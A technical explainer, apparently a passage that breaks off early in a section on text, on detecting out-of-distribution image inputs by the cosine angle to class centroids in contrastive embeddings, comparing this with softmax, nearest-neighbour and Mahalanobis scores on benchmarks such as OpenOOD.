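# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by their angle to class centroids in contrastive embeddings

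## Unfamiliar inputs, embeddings and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and inputs that don't are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters most for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes but in practice also receive inputs that belong to none of them. In one simple approach, the network turns each input into a vector, and training makes the vectors of each class point in roughly the same direction. The detector then flags an input if its vector makes too wide an angle with the average direction of every class. Researchers disagree about whether that angle carries enough information. Much of their evidence consists of benchmark figures, which mean little unless the reader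 knows which inputs counted as OOD and how detectors were scored.

### Why a classifier cannot abstain

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier can't assign any to "none of the above". They depend only on the differences between logits. A classifier of T-shirts and trousers that computes logits of 3 and 0 gives "T-shirt" a probability of 95%. Logits of −7 and −10 give the same 95%, although one might read them as evidence against both garments. In Carpentries Incubator's online lesson *OOD detection*, students train a network on these two garments and then feed it pictures of sandals, many of which it confidently labels as T-shirts.

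Classifiers can also be confident about pure noise. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random pixels to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the winning digit received an average probability of 91%. For printed letters the average was 92%. They also found that the winning probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on inputs the classifier gets right, so it has some use for ranking inputs from familiar to strange even though it is misleading as a measure of confidence.

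*OpenOOD*, a benchmark suite (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), describes ordinary classifiers as resting on a closed-world assumption that all test data come from the training distribution. A detector drops this assumption but leaves the classifier's list of classes unchanged. It computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the system keeps the classifier's label; otherwise it abstains and may pass the input to a person. The score may be the highest softmax probability or the centroid-angle score, which is the largest cosine between the input's vector and any class average. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the common practice of choosing $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of in-distribution data, such as 95%. Raising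 $\lambda$ produces more false alarms (flagged in-distribution inputs), and lowering it produces more misses (accepted out-of-distribution inputs).

### New classes and new conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because its class is new. For example, a driving system whose training data contained no bicycles has no correct label for one. An input can also belong to a known class but appear under new conditions, as when the same system drives at night. This is covariate shift, a change in the appearance or source of inputs whose classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives both examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses a model trained on daytime images and deployed after dark as its standard example, in which contrast and brightness change.

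The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, and a new class as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, which also changes $P(X)$. A score based only on inputs can easily fail to distinguish a new class from a change of lighting, because both produce unusual inputs.

Whether the confusion is an error depends on what the detector is for. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor to the 2022 suite, hold that the classifier should still label a blurry image of a dog, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* treats the night-time case differently, because the classifier is likely to be less accurate on such images and an operator may well want a warning. Most benchmarks use only clean ID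 images, so the question does not arise. Zhang and colleagues added a harder setting, "full-spectrum" detection, which mixes in corrupted images (15 types of corruption at five severities), renditions in other styles and newly collected photographs of the same classes, and counts all of them as ID. Every method they tried had serious trouble in this setting.

New classes also differ in how much they resemble the training classes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox is near-OOD because it resembles them, and a mountain landscape is far-OOD. Yang and colleagues separated the two by style. Their near-OOD sets show new classes in much the same kind of picture, and their far-OOD sets change the kind of picture too. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near-OOD images are small photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD images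 show digits, textures or scenery. Even here, Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from one near-OOD set because they overlapped with the CIFAR images. For ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection with a thousand varied classes, they found no clear division by meaning and grouped the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, which is partly why near-OOD sets are harder on ImageNet.

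### Embeddings and contrastive training

A neural network processes an image in layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to combinations of these that help tell the classes apart. An embedding is the vector that a layer near the output computes for an input. Detectors usually use the embedding from the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits.

Ordinary classifier training raises the probability assigned to the correct label and arranges the embeddings only as a by-product. Contrastive training acts on the embeddings directly by comparing inputs with each other. Its self-supervised form needs no labels. It uses two altered copies, or views, of each image, made for instance by cropping or rotating it, and trains the model to pull the two views together and push them away from the views of all other images. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla,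 Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced supervised contrastive (SupCon) training, which uses labels to pull together all views of the same class.

Their network has two parts. An encoder maps each view to a vector of 2,048 numbers, the embedding, and a small additional network, the projection head, maps the embedding to a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. Both vectors are rescaled to length one, but the loss, which training minimizes, is computed on $z$ alone. Practitioners discard the projection head after training because, as *Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) notes, embeddings from before the head work better in practice on later tasks. A detector may well use these embeddings, to which the loss was never directly applied. Any effect of the loss on the arrangement of the $z$ vectors then holds for the embeddings only to the extent that the head preserves it.

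For a batch of $N$ images, and so $2N$ views, the SupCon loss starts from a fraction for each pair of different views $i$ and $p$:

$$q_{ip} = \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p / \tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a / \tau}}$$

The loss itself is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2N} \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log q_{ip}$$

Each view $i$ is the anchor in turn. $P(i)$ is the set of its positives, meaning all other views with the same label, and $|P(i)|$ is their number. The sum over $a \neq i$ covers every other view in the batch, whatever its label. The dot product $z_i \cdot z_p$ measures how closely the two vectors align. $q_{ip}$ is the share of the anchor's total similarity that goes to positive $p$, and its negative logarithm is small when that share is large. The loss averages this negative logarithm over each anchor's positives, then sums over all anchors.

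The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes close views from distant ones. Khosla and colleagues set it to 0.1. At that value a view with dot product 0.9 weighs $e^{9}/e^{5}$, or about 55 times, as much as a view with 0.5, compared with 1.5 times as much at a temperature of 1. The loss therefore strongly pushes away negatives (views of other classes) that lie close to the anchor and barely pushes those already far away.

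A batch of four photographs, two of cats, one of a dog and one of a truck, yields eight views. If the anchor is a view of the first cat, it has three positives under SupCon, the other view of that cat and both views of the second, and four negatives. The fractions for the three positives add up to at most one, and the average of their negative logarithms is lowest when they are equal, so training pushes the network to place the anchor equally close to all three.

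The self-supervised loss is the same expression with a single positive, the other view of the anchor's own image:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{self}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2N} \log q_{i\,j(i)}$$

Here $j(i)$ is the index of that other view. In the example, both views of the second cat count as negatives, so training pushes the two cats' embeddings apart. This loss does not make a class gather around one direction, which a method based on class averages needs. The labels also help ordinary classification. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, Khosla and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy with SupCon training, 70.7% with a self-supervised method and 75.3% with ordinary training. Small changes to the formula can matter too. When they moved the average over positives inside the logarithm, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

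### Angle and distance on the unit sphere

The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing a vector by its length gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Vectors of length 1 form the unit sphere (a hypersphere in more than three dimensions), and the cosine between any two of them is their dot product.

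On the sphere there is also the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between two points. Expanding its square gives

$$\|u - v\|^2 = u \cdot u - 2\,u \cdot v + v \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

because $u \cdot u$ and $v \cdot v$ are both 1. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5 and the distance is 1; at 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the distance about 1.41. The distance shrinks whenever the cosine grows, so the two put any set of inputs in the same order of strangeness, and a threshold on one translates exactly into a threshold on the other. An angle of 30 degrees, a cosine of 0.866 and a distance of 0.518 are the same cut.

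Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are therefore equivalent measures when the vectors are first rescaled to length one. Ming and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they compare an input with its neighbours in the training data. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) proves a version of it for distances to class centroids. A class centroid needs to be rescaled to length one before the equivalence applies, because the average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than one. If $m$ is such an average, its squared distance from a unit vector $u$ is $1 + \|m\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot m$, and the term $\|m\|^2$ differs from class to class, so the ranking can change.

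### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

Suppose a detector computes the cosine to the nearest class centroid for 20 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs, with these results:

| Score (cosine) | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more normal than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Here, each of the ten ID inputs at 0.90 outscores 19 OOD inputs, each of the nine at 0.70 outscores 18, and the one at 0.50 outscores 10. That makes 362 correctly ordered pairs out of 400, an AUROC of 90.5%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the highest softmax probability separated handwritten digits from printed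 letters with an AUROC of 85%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing the cosine with the angle or the distance, with the sign reversed, doesn't change it.

AUROC involves no threshold, but a working detector needs one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, usually means the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 ID inputs puts the threshold at 0.70. Two of the 20 OOD inputs are also accepted, so FPR95 is 10%, where lower is better. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same improvement. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports a rise in AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1% on one pair of datasets, which looks modest, but FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

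The definition of FPR95 treats ID inputs as the "positive" class. Some researchers make OOD inputs positive instead but keep the name, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs in the table, the detector must flag everything that scores 0.80 or less. That includes ten ID inputs, so this version of FPR95 is 50% for the same detector and scores.

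Wang and Xiao use this reversed meaning and state it openly. Zhang and colleagues also use it in the 2023 version of OpenOOD, through their choice of positive class, although the 2022 version treated ID inputs as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) keeps the usual meaning. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two meanings without explanation. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat the same class as positive. AUROC does not have this problem, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores does not change which pairs are ranked correctly.

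AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are. If ten inputs in a thousand are OOD, a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs will raise about 50 false alarms and catch at most ten OOD inputs, even if its AUROC is high.

Averaging over kinds of OOD input can also mislead, because which score works better can depend on the kind. Zhang and colleagues compared two scores on ImageNet-1K, using a network trained in the standard way. On far-OOD sets, a score based on the distance to nearby training embeddings had an AUROC of 90.2%, against 85.2% for the highest softmax probability. On near-OOD sets, the softmax probability did better, with 76.0% against 71.1%.

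## The view that the angle to a class centroid is enough

The centroid-angle score keeps one direction per class and discards everything else about the training embeddings, including their lengths, how widely each class spreads and whether a class forms several clusters. Its defenders hold that this loses little useful information. Under one probability model the discarded information makes no difference, and on some benchmarks the score does about as well as methods that store far more.

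### How the algorithm works

The method needs a trained network, its labelled training examples and some ID examples for setting the threshold.

1. Run every training example through the network and record its embedding $z_i$.
2. For each class $c$, average the embeddings of its examples to get $m_c$.
3. Divide the average by its length to get the class centroid, $\mu_c = m_c / \|m_c\|$.
4. For a new input $x$ with embedding $z$, compute the cosine with every centroid and keep the largest:

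$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{\mu_c \cdot z}{\|z\|}$$

5. Flag the input if $S(x)$ falls below the threshold $\lambda$, which usually accepts 95% of ID examples.

Suppose a network with three-dimensional embeddings has a "cat" centroid at (1, 0, 0) and a "truck" centroid at (0, 1, 0), and the detector flags inputs more than 30 degrees from both. An input embedded at (0.96, 0.28, 0) has a cosine of 0.96 with "cat" and 0.28 with "truck". It lies about 16 degrees from "cat", so the detector accepts it. An input embedded halfway between the centroids, at (0.707, 0.707, 0), lies 45 degrees from both, so the detector flags it.

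A third input, at (0.5, 0, 0.866), lies 60 degrees from "cat" and 90 degrees from "truck", so the detector flags it too. But a softmax over the same two cosines, at a temperature of 0.1, gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%, because it depends only on the difference between the two cosines, 0.5 and 0. The centroid-angle score depends on the 0.5 itself.

The order of steps 2 and 3 affects the direction of the centroid. Suppose a class has two training embeddings, one pointing at 0 degrees with length 9 and the other at 40 degrees with length 1. Their average points at about 4 degrees because the long vector dominates it. Scaling both vectors to length one before averaging gives 20 degrees instead. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of the score called Class Typical Matching (CTM), which averages first.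 Wang and Xiao point out that its centroids therefore lean towards training examples with long embeddings, even though the score ignores the length of a new input's embedding.

Rescaling embeddings before averaging them seems to make little difference in practice. Wang and Xiao also built centroids from rescaled embeddings, using 80 training images per class on CIFAR and 12 on ImageNet, whereas CTM uses all of them. Across eight benchmark tasks, the AUROC of the two versions never differed by more than 1.4 points, and some of that gap may come from the number of images. When the embeddings already have length one, as in Khosla and colleagues' contrastive network, rescaling them first doesn't change the centroid.

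The score takes little time and memory to compute. Once the network has produced an embedding, the detector needs one dot product per class. For ImageNet-1K and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, it stores about two million numbers for the centroids, while a nearest-neighbour detector that keeps all 1.2 million training embeddings stores about 2.5 billion. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, timed a closely related score that uses the same dot products. Excluding the network's own running time, it took 0.27 microseconds per ImageNet image, compared with 336 for the nearest-neighbour search. Wang and Xiao included the network's running time and found that CTM took between 0.6% less and 4.3% more time than using the highest softmax probability.

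### From nearest class means to angles

The idea comes from the nearest-class-mean classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest class average. This classifier always assigns a class, so a detector needs an additional test to reject inputs. *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper on African animals, uses a detector that accepts an image only if the nearest class mean and a separately trained classifier give the same species.

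Most detectors in this line use the distance itself. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which represents each class by the average logits of its correctly classified training examples. Bendale and Boult considered putting one threshold on the distance to this average. Earlier work had done so with features that a separate training step had put on a common scale, but in an ordinary deep network the classes were too uneven for a shared threshold. For each class, they instead fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve gives the probability that a new input is an outlier for that class. OpenMax uses these probabilities to revise the scores of the top few classes and, as *MetaMax* (2022) describes, adds a score for an extra "unknown" class.

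The centroid-angle score uses a single threshold again instead of a curve for each class. This works only if something else has made the classes comparable, which contrastive training might do.

An early method that classified inputs by angle still used vector length to detect unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018) trained networks to output vectors that point the same way as word embeddings (vectors that represent a word's meaning) of the correct label. They picked the class by cosine distance but flagged an input when its output vectors were too short. Nguyen and colleagues later used direction both to classify inputs and to detect unfamiliar ones.

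Recent work uses the angle in settings where estimating a full probability density seems infeasible. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures novelty by the cosine distance to the nearest class mean in features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. The paper's reasons are that density estimates are unreliable in so many dimensions and that the direction of DINOv2 features carries meaning. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) applies the same rule at several layers of a network and takes a weighted average of the largest cosine from each.

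### When the largest cosine gives the right ranking

A natural standard for a detector is the probability density of the ID data: the lower the density at an input's embedding, the stranger the input. The centroid-angle score meets a version of this standard if each class follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on the unit sphere of a round bell curve. For a unit vector $z$ and a class $c$ with centroid $\mu_c$, the density is

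$$p(z \mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_c \cdot z}$$

The concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly directions gather around the centroid. At $\kappa = 0$ they cover the sphere evenly. $Z_d(\kappa)$ is a constant that makes the density add up to one over the sphere in $d$ dimensions. Taking logarithms, and writing $\theta_c$ for the angle between $z$ and $\mu_c$, gives

$$\log p(z \mid c) = \log Z_d(\kappa) + \kappa \cos\theta_c$$

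If every class has the same $\kappa$, the first term is the same for all classes and inputs, so the density depends only on the cosine and increases with it. Ranking inputs by $S(x)$ is therefore the same as ranking them by their density under the best-fitting class. *MARVEL* (2026) describes the matching result for classification, which in this model reduces to comparing angles to class prototypes. Ming and colleagues designed the CIDER training method to produce embeddings of this form.

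The density under the best-fitting class is not the density of the ID data as a whole, which sums over classes. Burapacheep and Li prove that, for equally common classes, the overall density ranks inputs in the same order as

$$S_{\text{sum}}(z) = \tau \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\mu_c \cdot z / \tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

This sum is never smaller than the largest cosine and exceeds it by at most $\tau \log C$. It comes close to that upper limit only when many classes are about equally near. With $\kappa = 10$ and the cat and truck centroids, the halfway input has a largest cosine of 0.707 and an $S_{\text{sum}}$ of 0.776. An input at (0.75, 0, 0.661), which is close only to "cat", scores 0.750 on both. The halfway input is therefore the more unusual of the two by largest cosine but the more normal by overall density. Which order is better depends on where OOD inputs fall. If a fox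 falls between "cat" and "dog", adding the two densities makes it look more familiar, so the largest cosine may well be the better score.

Unequal class sizes cause a similar discrepancy. Burapacheep and Li handle them by weighting each term in the sum by the class's share of the data. At $\kappa = 10$, if one class is ten times rarer than another, an input's cosine to the rarer class's centroid must be 0.23 higher for both classes to contribute equally to the overall density. The centroid-angle score ignores class size, so a typical member of a rare class doesn't score as more unusual than a typical member of a common one. An operator would want this for many uses.

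Unequal concentrations do more damage. Each class now has its own $\kappa_c$, and

$$\log p(z \mid c) = \log Z_d(\kappa_c) + \kappa_c \cos\theta_c$$

The cosine alone no longer determines the order, because each class multiplies it by a different factor and adds a different constant. This constant generally involves a Bessel function of $\kappa_c$, as *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, but in three dimensions it is $\kappa_c / (4\pi \sinh \kappa_c)$.

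Suppose cats are tightly clustered, with a concentration of 50, and trucks loosely, with a concentration of 5. An input at (0.866, 0.5, 0) lies 30 degrees from "cat" and 60 degrees from "truck", so the angle assigns it to "cat". But its density is nearly seven times higher under "truck", because only about one cat in 800 lies more than 30 degrees from its centroid, while 8% of trucks lie more than 60 degrees from theirs. A shared threshold of 30 degrees would also raise a false alarm on about half of all trucks but almost no cats.

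### Why OOD inputs do not lie at right angles

In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost perpendicular. We can rotate the axes so that a centroid points along the first one, which makes the cosine between the centroid and a random unit vector equal to that vector's first coordinate. In 128 dimensions, the squares of the vector's coordinates add up to one, and since no coordinate is special, each square averages 1/128. The cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.088, in magnitude, which corresponds to an angle about 5 degrees from a right angle. About 95% of random directions lie between 80 and 100 degrees from the centroid.

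The score uses the largest of many cosines, which makes the angle somewhat smaller. A random direction is on average about 82 degrees from the nearest of ten unrelated centroids, and about 73 degrees from the nearest of a thousand. Even so, if OOD inputs had random embeddings and the training classes were reasonably tight, almost any threshold would detect the OOD inputs.

Real OOD inputs form much smaller angles with ID data than the roughly 90 degrees expected between random directions in high dimensions. In a 128-dimensional SupCon embedding trained on CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average angle of only 29.86 degrees between ID and OOD data. The network computes an embedding from the visual features that helped it separate the training classes, and most photographs contain some of them. A fox has fur and pointed ears, so it activates many of the same features as a cat. Many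 ordinary image classifiers narrow the angles further, because their penultimate layer produces no negative numbers, and two random directions with no negative coordinates are only about 50 degrees apart. High-dimensional geometry therefore guarantees little about OOD detection, and the useful evidence comes from tests on real data.

### Class Typical Matching

Nguyen and colleagues started from a rival score, the largest logit. For class $k$, with weight vector $w_k$ and bias $b_k$ in the network's last layer, the logit is

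$$f_k = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos(w_k, z) + b_k$$

The length of the embedding, $\|z\|$, is the same for every class, so it gives little information about which class fits best, but it does scale up the largest logit. With weights of length one and no bias, an embedding of length 20 at a cosine of 0.3 gets a logit of 6, while one of length 8 at a cosine of 0.7 gets 5.6. Nguyen and colleagues observed that OOD embeddings can be long, and concluded that length can make OOD inputs look in-distribution. Weight lengths and biases can also distort the score. An OOD input assigned to a class with a large weight vector gets a higher score without fitting that class any better. *MARVEL* adds that in datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones, embedding length often follows class frequency, so classifiers that depend on length favour the common classes.

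Nguyen and colleagues also offered a theoretical argument. Suppose a small change to the last layer's weights makes the network less certain about a typical member of a class. If the same change strongly affects the output for a new input, the network processes the two inputs similarly. They measured this by comparing the gradients for the two inputs. The result is the product of a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities and the cosine between the embeddings. This shows that the cosine is part of a sensible similarity measure, but it gives no reason to drop the other factor, which CTM leaves out.

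Their most informative experiment separates two changes that CTM makes at once. In trained networks, they first replaced the logits with the cosines to the classifier's own weight vectors, which removes all lengths and biases, and then replaced the weight vectors with class means. The table gives the AUROC for each version, averaged over several OOD datasets.

| Network and ID data | Unmodified | Cosine to weights | Cosine to class means |
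|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 79.8% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 89.1% |

Removing lengths had mixed effects, and on DenseNet with CIFAR-100 it reduced performance by five points. Most of the gain came from the class means. The experiment is therefore better evidence that centroids are useful reference directions than that length is harmful. Using the class means to classify inputs also lowered accuracy, from 75.1% to 71.7% on DenseNet with CIFAR-100. A detector can avoid that loss by keeping the classifier's label and using the centroids only to decide whether to flag the input.

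On the full CIFAR benchmarks, with DenseNet and six OOD datasets, CTM did about as well as nearest-neighbour distance. CTM's AUROC was 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 89.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.7% and 87.6% for nearest-neighbour distance. Nguyen and colleagues tried six neighbourhood sizes for nearest-neighbour distance and reported the best, so the comparison did not favour CTM. The highest softmax probability was well behind, at 92.5% and 74.4%. On ImageNet-1K, with a ResNet-50 network, CTM had an FPR95 of about 39%, compared with 54% for nearest-neighbour distance and 67% for softmax.

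Two further tests show how much the result depends on the embedding. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, CTM had the lowest average FPR95 on ImageNet, but its AUROC of 84.4% was below that of two scores computed from the classifier's output. The choice of layer also matters a great deal. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, CTM's AUROC was 54.8% before the network's main blocks, barely better than guessing. It rose to 80.4% after the last of these blocks and reached 89.1% only at the penultimate layer.

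### A re-test on near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

Nguyen and colleagues reported averages over OOD sets mainly of digits, textures and scenes, which show little about how well CTM detects new classes that resemble the training classes. Wang and Xiao later ran CTM and many other scores on OpenOOD v1.5 and reported near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. All the encoders were ordinary classifiers with no contrastive training. Their results, given as AUROC, include CADRef, a 2025 method that compares an input with its class in more detail than a single centroid allows. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

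| Task | CTM | Softmax | Nearest neighbour | CADRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-200 | 83.1% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 85.6% |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-1K | 75.7% | 76.0% | not run | 79.6% |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 90.7% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 77.8% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
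| Far-OOD, ImageNet-200 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Far-OOD, ImageNet-1K | 95.2% | 85.2% | not run | 96.3% |

CTM performs well on average. Among the 16 scoring configurations that Wang and Xiao ran on all eight tasks, its mean AUROC rank was 6.0, tied with Scale and behind only CADRef (4.0) and a mixture of centroid and softmax scores (5.75). Softmax alone averaged 11.25. CTM's results are also steady across tasks, whereas Scale had the best AUROC on both ImageNet-1K tasks but only 82.6% on near-OOD for CIFAR-10, well below plain softmax.

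The average hides a difference between far-OOD and near-OOD results. On far-OOD, CTM beats softmax on every task, by ten points on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD, it beats softmax only on CIFAR-10. It trails by at most 0.3 points on the other three tasks, so replacing softmax confidence with the angle brought no benefit there. With another network, DenseNet-121, the near-OOD deficit on ImageNet-1K grew to about 2.4 points, while the far-OOD lead stayed above nine points.

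A plausible reason is that a new class resembling a known one has a similar direction, and with a thousand centroids there is nearly always a close match. Softmax confidence carries different information, because it falls when several classes fit about equally well, even if the best fit is close. Wang and Xiao's mixture of the two scores supports this reading. On a validation set, the correlation between softmax and centroid scores for OOD inputs was 0.88 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.41 for ImageNet-1K. Adding softmax to the version with 12 images per class raised its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 74.3% to 76.3%, which should not have happened if the angle were enough. The extra information does not always help, since the same mixture did slightly worse than the angle alone on far-OOD inputs with CIFAR-100.

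*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), another independent comparison, links the score's success to the shape of the embeddings. It tested 22 scores. On small convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on logits did best on near-OOD data, and CTM was among the leaders as the OOD data became more distant. CTM was also the strongest choice when a single score had to be fixed for a new network of this type. On vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights, the best methods measured how poorly an embedding fits the main directions of variation in the training data.

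The two kinds of network differed in their degree of neural collapse, in which each class's training embeddings shrink towards their mean and the means line up with the classifier's weights. On a measure of misalignment between means and weights, the small networks scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. CTM did best where collapse was strong, which fits the von Mises-Fisher argument, since a single direction summarizes a tight cluster well.

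Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also examined 47 ImageNet classifiers of many designs. For each classifier, they measured how far a score fell short of the best available score, using a measure of the errors the detector misses. CTM's average shortfall was 14.9 thousandths on near-OOD inputs and 5.5 on far-OOD inputs. The best fixed choices of score had shortfalls of 2.8 and 3.3, and the best one on near-OOD inputs used only the classifier's output. They did not test supervised contrastive encoders, so the contrastive case depends on whether SupCon training produces the tight, evenly spread classes that CTM needs.

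## The view that each cluster's spread must be measured

The centroid-angle score ignores the direction in which an input deviates from a centroid, so any two inputs 15 degrees from the "cat" centroid get the same score. The objection is that real clusters are stretched. For instance, a network may give cats of every colour nearly the same embedding, while a change of pose moves the embedding a long way. A deviation of 15 degrees is then ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another, and the angle alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

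Suppose the embeddings of a class vary around their centroid with a standard deviation of 5 degrees in one direction and 20 degrees in the perpendicular direction. An input 15 degrees from the centroid in the narrow direction is 3 standard deviations away, and only about one class member in 370 deviates that far. The same angle in the wide direction is 0.75 standard deviations, and nearly half the class deviates further.

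The stretch also makes a single angle a poor threshold. A detector that uses only the angle needs a limit of about 40 degrees to accept 95% of this class, because the class spreads so far in the wide direction. That limit also accepts inputs 8 standard deviations from the centroid in the narrow direction. A limit of 2.45 standard deviations accepts the same 95%, but it equals 12 degrees in the narrow direction and 49 in the wide one.

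### Mahalanobis distance

The usual way to count in standard deviations is the Mahalanobis distance. For an embedding $z$ and a class average $m_c$, its square is

$$d_c^2(z) = (z - m_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - m_c)$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. In the example, $\Sigma$ has 25 and 400 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance is $225/25 = 9$ in the narrow direction and $225/400 = 0.5625$ in the wide one, so the distances are 3 and 0.75.

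A detector can estimate one covariance matrix per class, or a single matrix for all of them:

$$\Sigma_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i \in c} (z_i - m_c)(z_i - m_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\, \Sigma_c$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The shared matrix is the average of the class matrices, weighted by class size. In either case, the detector flags an input if its smallest distance to any class is too large.

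If each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is

$$\log p(z \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_c^2(z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \Sigma_c + \text{constant}$$

If all classes share one covariance matrix, the determinant is the same for every class, so ranking inputs by their smallest distance gives the same order as ranking them by their density under the best-fitting class. If each class has its own matrix, the detector has to keep the determinant term, because otherwise almost every input looks close to a class with a very large spread.

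When the spread is equal in all directions, $\Sigma$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and the squared distance becomes $\|z - m_c\|^2 / \sigma^2$, which is the squared Euclidean distance scaled by a constant. If embeddings and centroids also have length one, this equals $(2 - 2\cos\theta_c)/\sigma^2$, which gives the same ranking as the centroid-angle score. The angle score is therefore a special case of the Mahalanobis distance, and the dispute is about how far real clusters are from round. A shared matrix accounts for stretching that all classes have in common, but if cats cluster tightly and trucks cluster loosely, each class needs its own matrix.

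### From image classifiers to text

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the score to Lee and colleagues, who in 2018 fitted a Gaussian to each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Lee and colleagues used features from both early and late layers, but later researchers have mostly used only the penultimate layer.

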